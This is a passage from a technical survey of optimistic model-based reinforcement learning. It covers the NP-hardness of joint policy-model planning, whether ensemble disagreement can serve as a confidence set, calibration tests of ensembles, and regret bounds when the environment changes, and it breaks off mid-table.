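Planning in one known model takes little computation when there are few states. With S = A = H = 10, dynamic programming takes about S²AH = 10,000 multiplications. But the computation grows with the number of states, and the factored MDP described earlier has 10¹² states. Deng, Devic and Juba (2022) note in *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* that planning is intractable in general even for a single known factored MDP.

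The computation needed to choose a policy and a model together depends on the shape of the model set, and regret bounds do not include it. The bound for SMRL, for example, assumes that the optimistic plan is available. Posterior sampling avoids the joint choice because it plans in one sampled model.

### A separate region for each state and action

UCRL2 constrains the transition probabilities of each state-action pair separately, so choosing favourable probabilities for one pair does not restrict the choice for another. The inner maximisation in extended value iteration is therefore a small linear program for each pair, with one unknown per next state.

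Suppose an action has led to three rooms with frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, the rooms have values of 8, 5 and 1, and the L1 limit c is 0.4. As in the earlier example, the planner moves 0.2 of the probability to the best room. The worst room has a probability of only 0.1, so the planner takes all of that and the other 0.1 from the middle room. The probabilities become 80%, 20% and 0%, and the average value rises from 6.4 to 7.4.

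Solving these problems one at a time avoids searching through every model in the set. If each of 100 state-action pairs had only two candidate distributions, the set would contain 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, models, but the planner would make only 100 comparisons per step.

In an environment that resets, this planner may use different transition probabilities for the same state-action pair at different steps, even if the real dynamics never change. Allowing this adds models to the set, so the plan's value cannot fall and the optimism inequality still holds.

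### Two doors and one caretaker

Suppose a caretaker always locks exactly one of two doors, A and B, and a robot does not know which. Each trip starts with equal probability in the room with door A or the room with door B. The robot gets a reward of 1 for going through a door, and it can always take a corridor for a reward of 0.6.

The set contains two models, one with A open and one with B open. The best plan has a value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8 in either model. A planner that treats each room separately uses the model with A open for the first room and the model with B open for the second, so it computes a value of 1, which no plan achieves in either model.

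With two models, the robot can plan in each and keep the better result. With 50 caretakers and 50 pairs of doors, there are about 10¹⁵ models, but the robot can still handle the pairs one by one. The search becomes hard when further conditions make the pairs depend on each other.

### A logic puzzle inside a planning problem

*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann et al., 2018) shows that this can happen with few states. The paper studies OLIVE, an algorithm for environments with a low Bellman rank. In each round, OLIVE picks the value function and policy with the highest predicted return among those whose average Bellman error is zero on every earlier data set. It uses averages because inputs such as camera images are too numerous to count individually. An average over several states links their values.

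The proof encodes 3-SAT as a choice that OLIVE has to make. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions such as "x₁ is true" or "x₂ is false". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets at least one condition in every clause. In terms of the delivery robot, the construction has three parts:

- Each variable has two lockers, labelled "true" and "false". One of them pays 1 and the other pays 0.
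- Each clause has a room with seven doors, one for each way of meeting at least one of its three conditions. A door leads to one of three lockers at random, one locker per variable. In the room for "x₁ true, or x₂ false, or x₃ true", the door for meeting only the first two conditions leads to the "true" locker of x₁, the "false" locker of x₂ or the "false" locker of x₃.
- At the start, the robot can go to a random clause room, pay a small fee to enter a particular one, or open one of a variable's two lockers at random.

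OLIVE's earlier rounds establish only that each pair of lockers gives an average reward of ½. The two predicted values in a pair must therefore add up to 1, which leaves every assignment possible.

OLIVE now looks for the highest starting value that any remaining candidate predicts. The predicted value of opening a random locker of a pair is ½, and the fee keeps the value of visiting a particular clause room below 1. Only going to a random clause room can have a predicted value of 1. This requires every clause room to have a value of 1, so each room must have a door whose three lockers are all worth 1. Predicted values lie between 0 and 1, so the other locker in each of those pairs must be worth 0. The lockers worth 1 therefore give an assignment that satisfies every clause.

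Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a candidate with a predicted value of 1. Finding OLIVE's optimum therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the MDP has only 601 states, but there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

A learner that recorded each locker's reward separately would know every reward after visiting each locker once, and could then find the best policy by dynamic programming, so the difficulty comes from OLIVE's constraints and not from this MDP. Dann and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard even if OLIVE needs only a close approximation. Their proof that OLIVE can reach these constraints in an actual run assumes that it breaks ties between equally good candidates in the worst possible way. NP-hardness is also a worst-case result, and existing programs solve many large 3-SAT formulas that arise in practice.

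The same paper gives an algorithm, VALOR, that avoids the joint choice by first estimating the values of later states and then optimising the policy with those values fixed, using standard optimisation routines. Its guarantee requires the hidden state behind the images to change deterministically, and on the order of M³H⁸A/ε⁵ episodes, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step. With M = H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, this is 4 × 10¹⁶ episodes, ignoring logarithms and the size of the function classes.

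### Searching for the worst model instead

A robust MDP also has a set of models, but the planner wants the policy with the lowest worst-case cost over that set. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding even a roughly optimal policy is NP-hard when the set is a finite list of models. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, total cost cannot exceed 10, and guaranteeing a cost within 3.6 of the optimum is NP-hard. Computing the worst-case cost of a single policy is easy, because the planner can evaluate it in each model on the list.

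Earlier papers, including one by Kitamura, had claimed that a gradient method always finds a near-optimal robust policy. Kitamura and colleagues refute this with an example that has two models and three states. The method starts at a policy with a cost of 0.505 and stays near it, although another policy has a cost of 0.1.

Optimistic planning avoids this hardness. An optimistic planner maximises over both policies and models, and the order of the two maximisations does not matter. The planner can therefore find the best policy for each model on the list and keep the policy-model pair with the highest value, so a list of 1,000 models takes 1,000 ordinary planning runs. A robust planner cannot do this because it needs a single policy that does well in all the models.

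Other results do carry over to optimistic planning. If the policy is fixed, finding the model with the highest reward is the same problem as finding the one with the highest cost, with rewards relabeled as costs. Kitamura and colleagues cite a proof that this problem is NP-hard for arbitrary sets of models, even to solve approximately. An environment with one action per state has only one policy, so optimistic planning is also NP-hard for arbitrary sets.

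| How the set limits its models | Optimistic planning | Robust planning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate region for each state and action | Dynamic programming | Dynamic programming |
| Known blend of unknown components, chosen independently | Dynamic programming | Dynamic programming |
| Explicit list of models | One ordinary plan per model | NP-hard |
| Arbitrary links between states | NP-hard | NP-hard |

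In the second row, different states share components but planning is still easy. Suppose every spot in a building is a known mix of smooth and rough floor, and the robot does not know where either kind of floor sends it. The most favourable behaviour of smooth floor is then the same at every spot, because it depends only on the values of the next states. With the caretaker's doors, the most favourable model differs from room to room, and this conflict is why links between states make planning hard.

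Deciding whether some policy meets several safety limits in every model of the set is NP-hard, even when the set has a separate region for each state and action. This robust planning result directly affects the safe learner described earlier.

### Enough data but not enough time

The result on OLIVE concerns a single algorithm, but *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for every algorithm. The limit applies to environments where the optimal values of states and of actions are both linear in d known features. The Bellman rank is then at most 2d, so a number of episodes polynomial in d is enough to find a good policy. But no randomised algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

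The construction resembles a panel of 100 switches with a list of rules, each giving required positions for three switches. A setting satisfies a rule if at least one of the three switches is in its required position. The panel always displays one rule that the current setting breaks, and the robot must flip one of the three switches in that rule. If exactly one setting satisfies all the rules, at least one of the three flips brings the robot closer to that setting.

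Reaching the correct switch setting gives a large reward. Running out of time gives a reward so small on average that a learner with polynomially many trials almost certainly sees none. If 50 switches are wrong and only one of the three possible flips is right at each step, random choices reach the solution without a mistake with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴.

In this construction the transitions are deterministic, there are only two or three actions, and the learner may query any state. The proof also allows a large error, since a policy only has to come within ¼ of the optimal value, which is at most 1. As in a sudoku, the available information determines the answer but does not make it easy to find.

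Optimistic algorithms for this linear class need only polynomially many episodes. If planning and all the other steps took polynomial time, the whole algorithm would run in polynomial time, which would contradict the theorem. Optimistic planning for this class must therefore be hard in the worst case.

The 2022 paper also proves a stronger bound under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which states that no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. If the hypothesis holds, the running time must grow faster than any polynomial in d, though not necessarily exponentially. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens this to a lower bound that is exponential in the number of features and the horizon. According to the 2022 paper, stronger assumptions can restore efficiency, such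 as linear transitions and a clear gap in value between the best action and the others.

### Bonuses instead of a search

For finite MDPs, the learner does not need to search a set of models at all. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that planning over separate regions is equivalent to planning in the fitted model with a bonus:

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bonus(s, a) }.

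The bonus is the gain from the inner maximisation. In the example with three rooms, it is 7.4 − 6.4 = 1.

The joint problem is not convex as first written, because it multiplies the unknown transition probabilities by the unknown frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. Neu and Pike-Burke replace this product with a single unknown, the frequency of each transition. The problem is then convex, so it has an equivalent dual problem whose unknowns are the values in the formula above. This reformulation relies on each state-action pair having its own region.

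The learner can also replace the exact bonus with any upper bound on it, as long as the learner caps each value at the largest reward still available. For UCRL2's regions, c times the spread of the next states' values is one such bound. It is simpler than the exact bonus, but in the example it equals 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, which is almost three times as large as necessary.

In linear MDPs, all states share the same unknown weights, so the natural confidence set limits the weights as a whole. Neu and Pike-Burke show that optimistic planning then means maximising a convex function over a convex set, which is intractable in general. Such a function can have many local maxima on the boundary of the set, and a planner that searches uphill from one starting point may stop at one that isn't the highest.

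If the learner instead uses a separate region for each state and action, planning reduces to adding bonuses, and the resulting algorithm is LSVI-UCB, from Jin and colleagues. Its regret bound is √d times the bound for the linked set, or ten times when d = 100. In 2020, Neu and Pike-Burke called it an open question whether an efficient algorithm could avoid this extra factor.

### Factored and linear-quadratic problems

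In a factored MDP, the probability of the next state is the product of the probabilities of the individual variables. If these are unknown, the planner has to optimise a polynomial, which is NP-hard in general even when the polynomial is quadratic. Deng and colleagues avoid the products by keeping a separate region for the probabilities of each small group of variables, without requiring the groups' probabilities to fit together into one model. Their method also covers moving objects that cannot occupy the same square, whose positions are therefore not independent.

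One approach is to assume that the optimal values are a weighted sum of known functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. The planner then has to find only the weights, but the weights must satisfy one constraint for every combination of state, action and step. With 20 state variables that each take four values, two actions and 20 steps, there are about 4 × 10¹³ constraints.

The planner can find a constraint that its current weights violate without listing all the constraints. To do this, it maximises a sum of local terms over all states. If the variables form a chain and each term involves two neighbours, the planner can eliminate one variable at a time, which takes about 300 evaluations instead of 10¹². The method depends on this local structure, and the learner must be given the functions and a good elimination order in advance.

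Linear-quadratic control, where dynamics are linear and costs are quadratic, allows a different relaxation. The planner adds an imaginary control to the fitted model's prediction, as H-UCRL does, and limits the square of this control by a quadratic function of the state and action. It requires the limit to hold only on average over the run, which again adds candidates and keeps the plan optimistic. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes exceeding the limit.

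For a fixed penalty weight, the costs are still quadratic and the dynamics linear, so a standard matrix equation, the Riccati equation, gives the best controller. The planner then searches for the weight at which the plan just meets the limit. For a robot arm with 14 state variables and 7 motor commands, this replaces a search over the 294 entries of two matrices with a search over one number. This method works only if such a weight exists. If the weight is too low, the planner can use the imaginary control to reduce the predicted cost without bound.

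### What an imprecise planner costs

When no exact method is available, practitioners use a heuristic search. Suppose its plan falls short of the optimistic optimum by at most η in each episode. The optimism inequality weakens to Ṽₖ ≥ V⋆ − η, so

V⋆ − Vₖ ≤ (Ṽₖ − Vₖ) + η.

Over K episodes, the regret bound grows by η · K.

The loss can be this large. Suppose a robot knows that one corridor has a reward of 0.5 and estimates the reward of another at 0.4 ± 0.2. An exact optimistic planner takes the second corridor because its reward may be 0.6. A heuristic planner might start from the fitted model, find the best policy for it, find the best model for that policy, and repeat until nothing improves. It first chooses the known corridor, which is better in the fitted model. Every model in the set gives that corridor the same value, so the search stops there with η = 0.1, the difference between 0.6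 and 0.5.

If the other corridor's true reward is 0.6, the robot loses 0.1 on every trip, or 100,000 after a million trips. As with the underrated corridor earlier, the robot's trips never correct the mistake, but here the confidence set is correct and the mistake comes only from the planner.

A fixed η eventually outweighs the rest of the bound. In the earlier example with S = A = H = 10, the best possible rate was about 316√K. An error of 0.1 per episode, which is 1% of the largest possible return, adds up to more than this after ten million episodes. After a billion episodes, the accumulated error is ten times as large as 316√K.

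Planning error does not worsen the regret rate if it shrinks quickly enough. Deng and colleagues let their planner miss by at most 1/√k in episode k, so the errors add up to at most 2√K over K episodes, or 2,000 after a million. This is practical because their problem is convex, and each extra digit of precision adds only a fixed number of rounds. This option isn't available in the hard cases, since OLIVE's problem is NP-hard even when the allowed error shrinks only polynomially with the problem's size.

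A heuristic search does not give η either. The value of the plan it finds is a lower bound on the optimistic optimum, but bounding η requires an upper bound, which a planner that ignores the links can provide. If that planner's value is 0.65 and the heuristic plan has an optimistic value of 0.6, then η is at most 0.05. Without such a check, a theorem that assumes exact optimistic planning does not cover the algorithm running on the robot, even if the confidence set is valid.

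## Can disagreement in an ensemble replace a confidence set?

Disagreement among several networks helps show where a model is likely to be wrong, but it cannot replace the confidence set in a regret proof. The networks can agree and all be wrong, and then their error bars exclude the true dynamics. Learners that explore with ensembles have still done well in simulation, and a similar learner has worked on one real model car. In direct tests from 2026, the spread of the networks' predictions often ranked errors in roughly the right order but understated their size, and in some image-based models it fell while the error grew.

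### Five networks and one push

An ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that learn the same dynamics from the same data. They differ in their random starting weights, in the order in which they receive the data, and sometimes in how the data are resampled. Training brings their predictions close together where data are plentiful, but elsewhere the predictions depend more on the starting weights and spread out. Practitioners use the standard deviation of the predictions, σ, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

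Suppose a robot can push off once to reach a charging pad 0.68 metres away. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the pad, loses 0.3 for pushing off, and gets 0 for staying put. The push would actually carry it 0.70 metres. In the first case, the five networks in the ensemble predict 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 metres, so the standard deviation σ of their predictions is 0.07. In the second, they predict five evenly spaced distances from 0.59 to 0.61 metres, so σ is 0.007.

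| How the learner uses the ensemble | Predictions from 0.50 to 0.70 m | Predictions from 0.59 to 0.61 m |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over the members (greedy) | Expects 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and stays | Expects −0.3 and stays |
| Draws one member per episode | Pushes in one episode in five | Stays |
| Plans with error bars of 2σ, like H-UCRL | Imagines up to 0.74 m and pushes | Imagines up to 0.61 m and stays |
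| Follows the average prediction and adds λσ to the reward | Pushes if λ is above 4.3 | Pushes only if λ is above 43 |

Drawing one member per episode, or ensemble sampling, imitates exact PSRL with a handful of fixed candidates in place of the full posterior.

### Why the members can all be wrong

In the second case every prediction is about 0.1 metres too low, and the error bars exclude the true 0.70 metres. Unless λ is very large, the robot never pushes and so never corrects the error, as with the underrated corridor earlier.

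Training does not prevent such a shared error. Far from the data, a network's prediction depends on how its architecture extrapolates, so five networks of the same design may extrapolate alike. They also share any flaw in that design. If no setting of the weights can represent a sudden drop at the edge of a dock, all five will miss the drop. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, makes the general point that an ensemble's spread measures at most the uncertainty about a model's parameters, not the inadequacy of the model itself.

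Many ensembles also share parts to save computation. In the robot model that Singh tested, five small output networks take their input from one shared network, and each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Such members can disagree only about information that the shared network passes on.

Five members would be too few for a confidence set even if they were exact samples from the posterior. Given the data, the true dynamics and the five members would then be six independent draws from the same distribution. For any one predicted number, the truth would be equally likely to hold each of the six ranks, so it would fall outside the members' range with probability 1/3. For a robot arm with 14 independent state variables, the chance that all 14 true values lie within range is (2/3)¹⁴, or about 0.3%. Widening the error bars by a factor β helps, but H-UCRL's theorem requires them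 to contain the true dynamics at every state and action simultaneously.

### H-UCRL's tests

In 2020, Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with a greedy learner and with ensemble sampling on simulated robot tasks. They used ensembles of five networks and averaged results over five random seeds. They penalized large actions in the rewards because this discourages random exploration.

The three methods differed most clearly on a pendulum that earns a reward only when it is upright. Doing nothing earns 0, while a small swing incurs a penalty and earns no reward, so a learner that explores by small variations has no incentive to continue. Without a penalty, all three methods solved the task. At a penalty weight of 0.1 the greedy learner succeeded only sometimes, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL swung the pendulum up.

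On Reacher and Pusher, where a simulated arm moves to a target or pushes an object to one, all the methods did equally well after 50 episodes. The rewards in these tasks fall smoothly with distance, so even a greedy learner can follow them. When the researchers changed Reacher to give reward only near the target, H-UCRL did better than the other methods, especially with larger penalties. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, H-UCRL learned faster than the others over 250 episodes at every penalty, including zero.

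Ensemble sampling did worse than its theory suggests. Curi and colleagues believe this is because it follows a single member for a whole episode, and a member may be optimistic in one region and pessimistic in another. Suppose a goal lies three uncertain moves away, and for each move one of five members, picked at random, predicts success. H-UCRL can use the favourable prediction at each move, so it finds a plan that reaches the goal. Ensemble sampling finds one only if the same member predicts success for all three moves, a 1 in 25 chance. Osband and Van Roy criticised optimism at every step for overstating the total uncertainty, but here that overstatement made up for too little variety in the ensemble.

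Curi and colleagues also take H-UCRL's success as a sign that the five networks gave adequate error bars for single steps. This is weak evidence, because error bars that are too narrow don't necessarily reduce the reward.

### How many members does sampling need?

The known theorems on ensemble size are for linear bandits, where each episode is a single decision and the reward is linear in d features. Each ensemble member typically fits the same data with its own random noise added, so the members differ even if they start from the same weights.

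*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) bounds the regret by that of exact Thompson sampling plus an error of order εK. For a fixed ε, the number of members needed grows only logarithmically with K, but the error grows linearly. Keeping the error at order √K requires ε = 1/√K and about AK members. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) reduces this to AK/d, which is still one member per episode if A = d. The table shows how the required ensemble size has fallen, for d = A = 10 and a million episodes, ignoring constants and, in the first two rows, logarithms.

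| Result | Members | In the example | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy (2017) | A·K | 10 million | Same order as Thompson sampling |
| *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) | AK/d | 1 million | Same order as Thompson sampling |
| *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) | d log K | 140 | (d log K)^(5/2) · √K |
| *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) | d log K | 140 | d^(3/2) · √K |
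| Hwang (2026) | d log d + d log log K | 50 | d^(3/2) · √K |

*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) gave the first regret bound for a structured problem that does not require the ensemble to grow in proportion to K. In the example, this bound is about 2 × 10⁸, far above the trivial limit of a million that holds if each episode can lose at most 1. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) lowers the bound to about 32,000, which matches the known rate for Thompson sampling. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang, 2026) reaches the same rate with fewer members by refreshing the ensemble only after the data have changed substantially.

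Methods of this kind need at least order d ensemble members. Suppose an arm's next state depends linearly on its 14 state variables and 7 motor commands, so d = 21. For each predicted variable, a member is then a list of 21 weights. The differences among five such lists span at most four directions, so there are at least 17 independent directions in which all five members agree exactly, regardless of the data. A neural network can usually be wrong in many more ways than a linear model with 21 weights, yet practitioners still use about five members. No theorem in this line of work covers neural networks or episodes of many steps.

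### Paying the learner for uncertainty

H-UCRL's imaginary controls become costly when the state has many variables. A simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 motor commands would need a planner for 88 controls. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, drop the imaginary controls and use the rule in the last row of the first table. In episode k, the learner chooses the policy that maximises

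E[ Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ) + λₖ · ‖σₖ(sₕ, aₕ)‖ ], with sₕ₊₁ = μₖ(sₕ, aₕ) + noise.

Here μₖ is the average prediction, σₖ is the vector of uncertainties in the state variables, and ‖·‖ is the vector norm. With λₖ = 0 the learner is greedy, and with a very large λₖ it ignores the reward and only explores. Any planner that can handle an ordinary reward can be used here.

Neu and Pike-Burke showed that a bonus can replace the search over models in finite and linear MDPs, and Curi and colleagues left the extension to continuous control to future work. Sukhija and colleagues prove this extension for Gaussian processes. They assume bounded rewards, Gaussian noise, continuous dynamics and policies, and a true function whose norm under the kernel is at most B. By a version of the simulation lemma, the difference between a policy's real value and its value under μₖ is then at most a multiple of the uncertainty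 along the simulated path. If λₖ is of order √γ, where γ is again the largest possible information gain, then with high probability the bonus is at least as large as this difference for every policy at once, which gives the optimism inequality.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over K episodes is at most of order

γ^(3/2) · √K,

where the hidden factor depends on the episode length. The bound of Kakade and colleagues is smaller by a factor of √γ, about 3 when γ = 10, but assumes exact optimistic planning. H-UCRL's factor, which is exponential in H, does not appear. For a squared-exponential kernel with five state and action variables, γ grows like (log K)⁶, so the bound contains (log K)⁹. This factor exceeds √K until about 10³⁴ episodes, which is still fewer than for H-UCRL with H = 20.

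The paper also proves sublinear regret in two other settings. For discounted rewards without a fixed horizon, the learner runs episodes whose length grows with log k. For an environment that never resets, the learner updates its policy only when the uncertainty accumulated since the last update passes a threshold.

The theorem covers only Gaussian processes, and only with the λ from the proof. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues tune λ, as most users of such bonuses do. Their Gaussian process experiments, on a pendulum and on a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, come closest to the theorem's setting. Across five seeds, SOMBRL did best, and H-UCRL came second with about three times as much computation. Sukhija and colleagues suspect that H-UCRL did worse because its planning problem is difficult.

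The larger experiments use neural networks:

- **Simulated robots.** An ensemble supplies σ, and an existing method sets λ automatically. SOMBRL matched or beat its greedy counterparts on every task, including the humanoid. On two tasks with rare rewards it succeeded and they failed.
- **Control from images.** The team added the bonus to Dreamer, which learns a policy from episodes imagined by its own model. Performance was about equal on most tasks, but better on Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object, and on the Atari game Venture, where plain Dreamer never scored. Adding a penalty for large actions made plain Dreamer fail on two further tests, and the version with the bonus earned much more.
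- **A real model car.** The task was to drift into a parking position. Here the model was a Bayesian neural network with rough physical knowledge built in, not a standard ensemble. The optimistic version learned the manoeuvre in 20 real episodes. The greedy version succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay at the start.

In simulation, the two versions of the car's learner did about equally well when the reward gave steady guidance, but their performance diverged as that guidance became rarer. Sukhija and colleagues expect their guarantee to extend to other calibrated models, which leaves open whether the networks in these experiments were calibrated.

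### Optimism about reward and state together

Imaginary controls and bonuses treat uncertainty about each state variable as independent of the reward. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) instead learns one joint distribution over the next state and its reward. Its algorithm, HOT-GP, uses a Gaussian process whose mean function is a neural network. At each imagined step, HOT-GP draws a reward from above a percentile of the predicted reward distribution, then takes the mean next state given that reward. The percentile rises during training. If a high reward is plausible only when the robot ends up further left, the imagined robot moves left.

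On Half-Cheetah, HOT-GP performed as well after 250,000 steps as a standard model-free method does after 3 million. Its advantage over other model-based learners was larger on tasks with rare rewards. In a test where a robot had to visit valuable areas of a map, HOT-GP outperformed H-UCRL even when both were given the true reward function. Bayrooti and colleagues suggest that H-UCRL may aim for rewarding states that it cannot reach.

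HOT-GP performed worse in tests that removed the link between state and reward. It also performed worse when the learner imagined five steps at a time instead of one, which suggests that optimism helps only while the model's errors stay small. The paper supports HOT-GP with experiments, most of them averaged over ten seeds, but offers no regret bound.

### Does the spread track the error?

If the spread were too small by a constant factor, tuning β or λ could correct it. Singh tested for this on a published model of a four-legged robot, whose designers subtract the ensemble's disagreement from the reward to keep a policy away from unreliable predictions. The test used 20 separate 400-step stretches of recorded motion. After 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would mean that disagreement puts the errors in exactly the right order.

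The ensemble's spread was much too small. Error bars of ±1σ should contain about 68% of the outcomes, but they contained 16% after one step and 4.6% after 100 steps. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step and 31 times as large after 100, so no single scaling factor would correct both. One cause is that the software feeds the average prediction back to all the members after each step. When Singh let each member continue from its own prediction, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. Training the members as fully separate networks also helped, but coverage stayed below 68%.

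Correcting even the one-step error bars that H-UCRL uses would greatly loosen its regret bound. Setting β = 6.6 would raise the factor β²⁰ in the bound to about 2.5 × 10¹⁶, and that β gives only 68% coverage on recorded data. Singh studied one robot walking on flat ground and trained no policy, so the test did not measure errors along optimised plans.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tests how well disagreement tracks error when the actions change. Five separately trained image-based models of a simulated cheetah predicted the results of five-step action sequences. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. With random actions it was 0.03, so disagreement gave almost no information about the error. Disagreement was also a worse guide to error when the starting situations were less familiar.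 An optimistic learner relies on disagreement mainly for unfamiliar actions. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking of errors for these models but made it slightly worse for two other types of model.

Disagreement can still catch some errors that planning exposes. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that replans with a learned model while the robot is acting, which takes the model away from its training data. The method cuts an imagined path short when two ensemble members differ by more than a threshold. Without this rule, replanning did worse than the original policy.

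*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing optimised plans. They trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated tasks with five seeds each, let the learned policy act for 50 steps inside the model, and ran the same actions in the real simulator. An ensemble of five predictors measured the uncertainty of each imagined step. In episodes that started from unfamiliar states, the uncertainty began high but soon fell to the level seen in episodes from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The models also systematically overestimated the reward.

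Berger and colleagues explain this by a pull towards familiar states. The imagined episode drifts back to situations that resemble the training data, where the ensemble members agree about what comes next, while the real robot is in a different state. In their example, an ensemble that predicted joint positions directly instead had high uncertainty when its predictions were unstable. The comparison is visual and covers a single task.

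An optimistic learner corrects overrated plans by trying them, so the vanishing uncertainty matters more than the overestimated rewards. SOMBRL's image-based version similarly measures disagreement in Dreamer's internal states, so if imagined trajectories into unfamiliar states drift back to familiar ones, the bonus for exploring may disappear after a few steps. The bonus was still large enough to help on Venture, but nobody has yet measured how often it is too small elsewhere.

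## What happens to the guarantees when the environment changes?

Every bound so far assumes that the environment stays the same. If it changes, old data may no longer describe it, so a confidence set can exclude the current environment even when data are plentiful and the model class is right. A learner that discards old data can still have sublinear regret if the total change is limited, but the known bounds for such methods usually grow like T^(2/3) or T^(3/4) instead of √T. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, every learner loses a constant amount of reward per step in the worst case.

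### Old data in a new environment

Suppose the door in the short corridor was open on 75% of the robot's first 10,000 trips. With a Hoeffding interval and δ = 0.01, the robot estimates the corridor's value at 0.75 ± 0.016. The caretaker then changes his habits, and the door is open on only 25% of trips. The interval still describes the past correctly, but it excludes the current value of 0.25.

The robot keeps taking the short corridor, and each trip lowers the average a little. The upper end of the interval falls below ½, the value of the long corridor, only after about 10,900 more trips, over which the robot loses about 2,700 units of reward. If the change had come after 100 trips, about 216 more would have been enough. A learner with more data from before a change therefore takes longer to detect it.

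A change for the better is harder to notice. In an earlier example, a robot rejected a corridor with a reward of 0.2 in favour of one with a known reward of 0.5. It returned to the rejected corridor only when the top of that corridor's slowly widening confidence interval reached 0.5 again. After a million trips, these returns are about 94,000 trips apart. If the rejected corridor's reward rises to 0.9 just after a return, the robot misses out on 0.4 per trip until the next one, or about 38,000 in total.

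### Regret against the best policy at each moment

Dynamic regret compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for the environment as it is in that episode:

Dynamic regret(K) = (V⋆₁ − V₁) + (V⋆₂ − V₂) + … + (V⋆_K − V_K),

where V⋆ₖ is the highest value that any policy can reach in episode k. Suppose the short corridor's door is open on 75% of the first 5,000 trips and on 25% of the next 5,000. Either corridor then averages ½ over the whole run, so a robot that always takes the long corridor does as well as the best single policy. Its dynamic regret is 1,250, because it could have earned an extra ¼ on each of the first 5,000 trips.

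In an environment that never resets, regret compares the learner's reward with the best long-run average reward under the current dynamics. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, justify this benchmark by proving that even the best learner can beat it only by an amount smaller than their regret bound.

Regret bounds measure change in two ways. One is the number L of periods in which the environment stays constant. The other is a variation budget, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Cheung and colleagues use a budget B_r for rewards and a budget B_p for transitions. At each step they take the largest change for any state and action, measured by L1 distance in the case of transitions. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, use a single budget Δ, which is at least the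 sum of the largest changes in any policy's value from one round to the next. (A round is an episode if the environment resets.)

Wei and Luo say the best possible growth rate for regret is the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T, even for a learner that knows L and Δ. The table shows both expressions for a million rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants, logarithms, the size of the environment and the extra √T.

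| How the environment changes | L | Δ | √(LT) | Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1,400 | 7,900 |
| A steady slide that adds up to 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 7,900 |
| A jump of 0.5 every 1,000 rounds | 1,000 | 500 | 32,000 | 79,000 |
| A change of 0.001 every round | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

A learner that was told when each period began would get the rate √(LT), because it could start afresh L times and lose about √(T/L) each time. The rate Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) comes from changes that are just too small to detect. In M rounds, a learner can detect differences down to about 1/√M. If the environment changes by that amount every M rounds, the changes add up to T/M^(3/2) and the learner loses about 1/√M per round. Setting the sum of the changes equal to the budget Δ gives M = (T/Δ)^(2/3) and a total loss of Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

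### Restarting UCRL2

The simplest remedy is to delete all data from time to time. Jaksch and colleagues let the environment change ℓ − 1 times, so it has ℓ constant periods, and restart UCRL2 at steps ⌈i³/ℓ²⌉ for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with δ/ℓ² in place of δ. If the diameter never exceeds D, the dynamic regret after T steps is at most

65 · ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · D · S · √(A · log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner has to know ℓ but not T. With ℓ = 8 it restarts 400 times in the first million steps, and by then the restarts are about 7,500 steps apart.

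The power ⅔ comes from balancing the cost of forgetting too early against the cost of forgetting too late. Suppose the learner restarts every M steps. At most ℓ of the intervals between restarts contain a change, and the learner may lose all the reward in them, up to ℓM. In each of the other intervals, of which there are at most T/M, UCRL2 has a regret of order √M, which adds up to T/√M. With a million steps and ℓ = 8, the two costs are:

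| Steps between restarts | Loss in intervals with a change | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|
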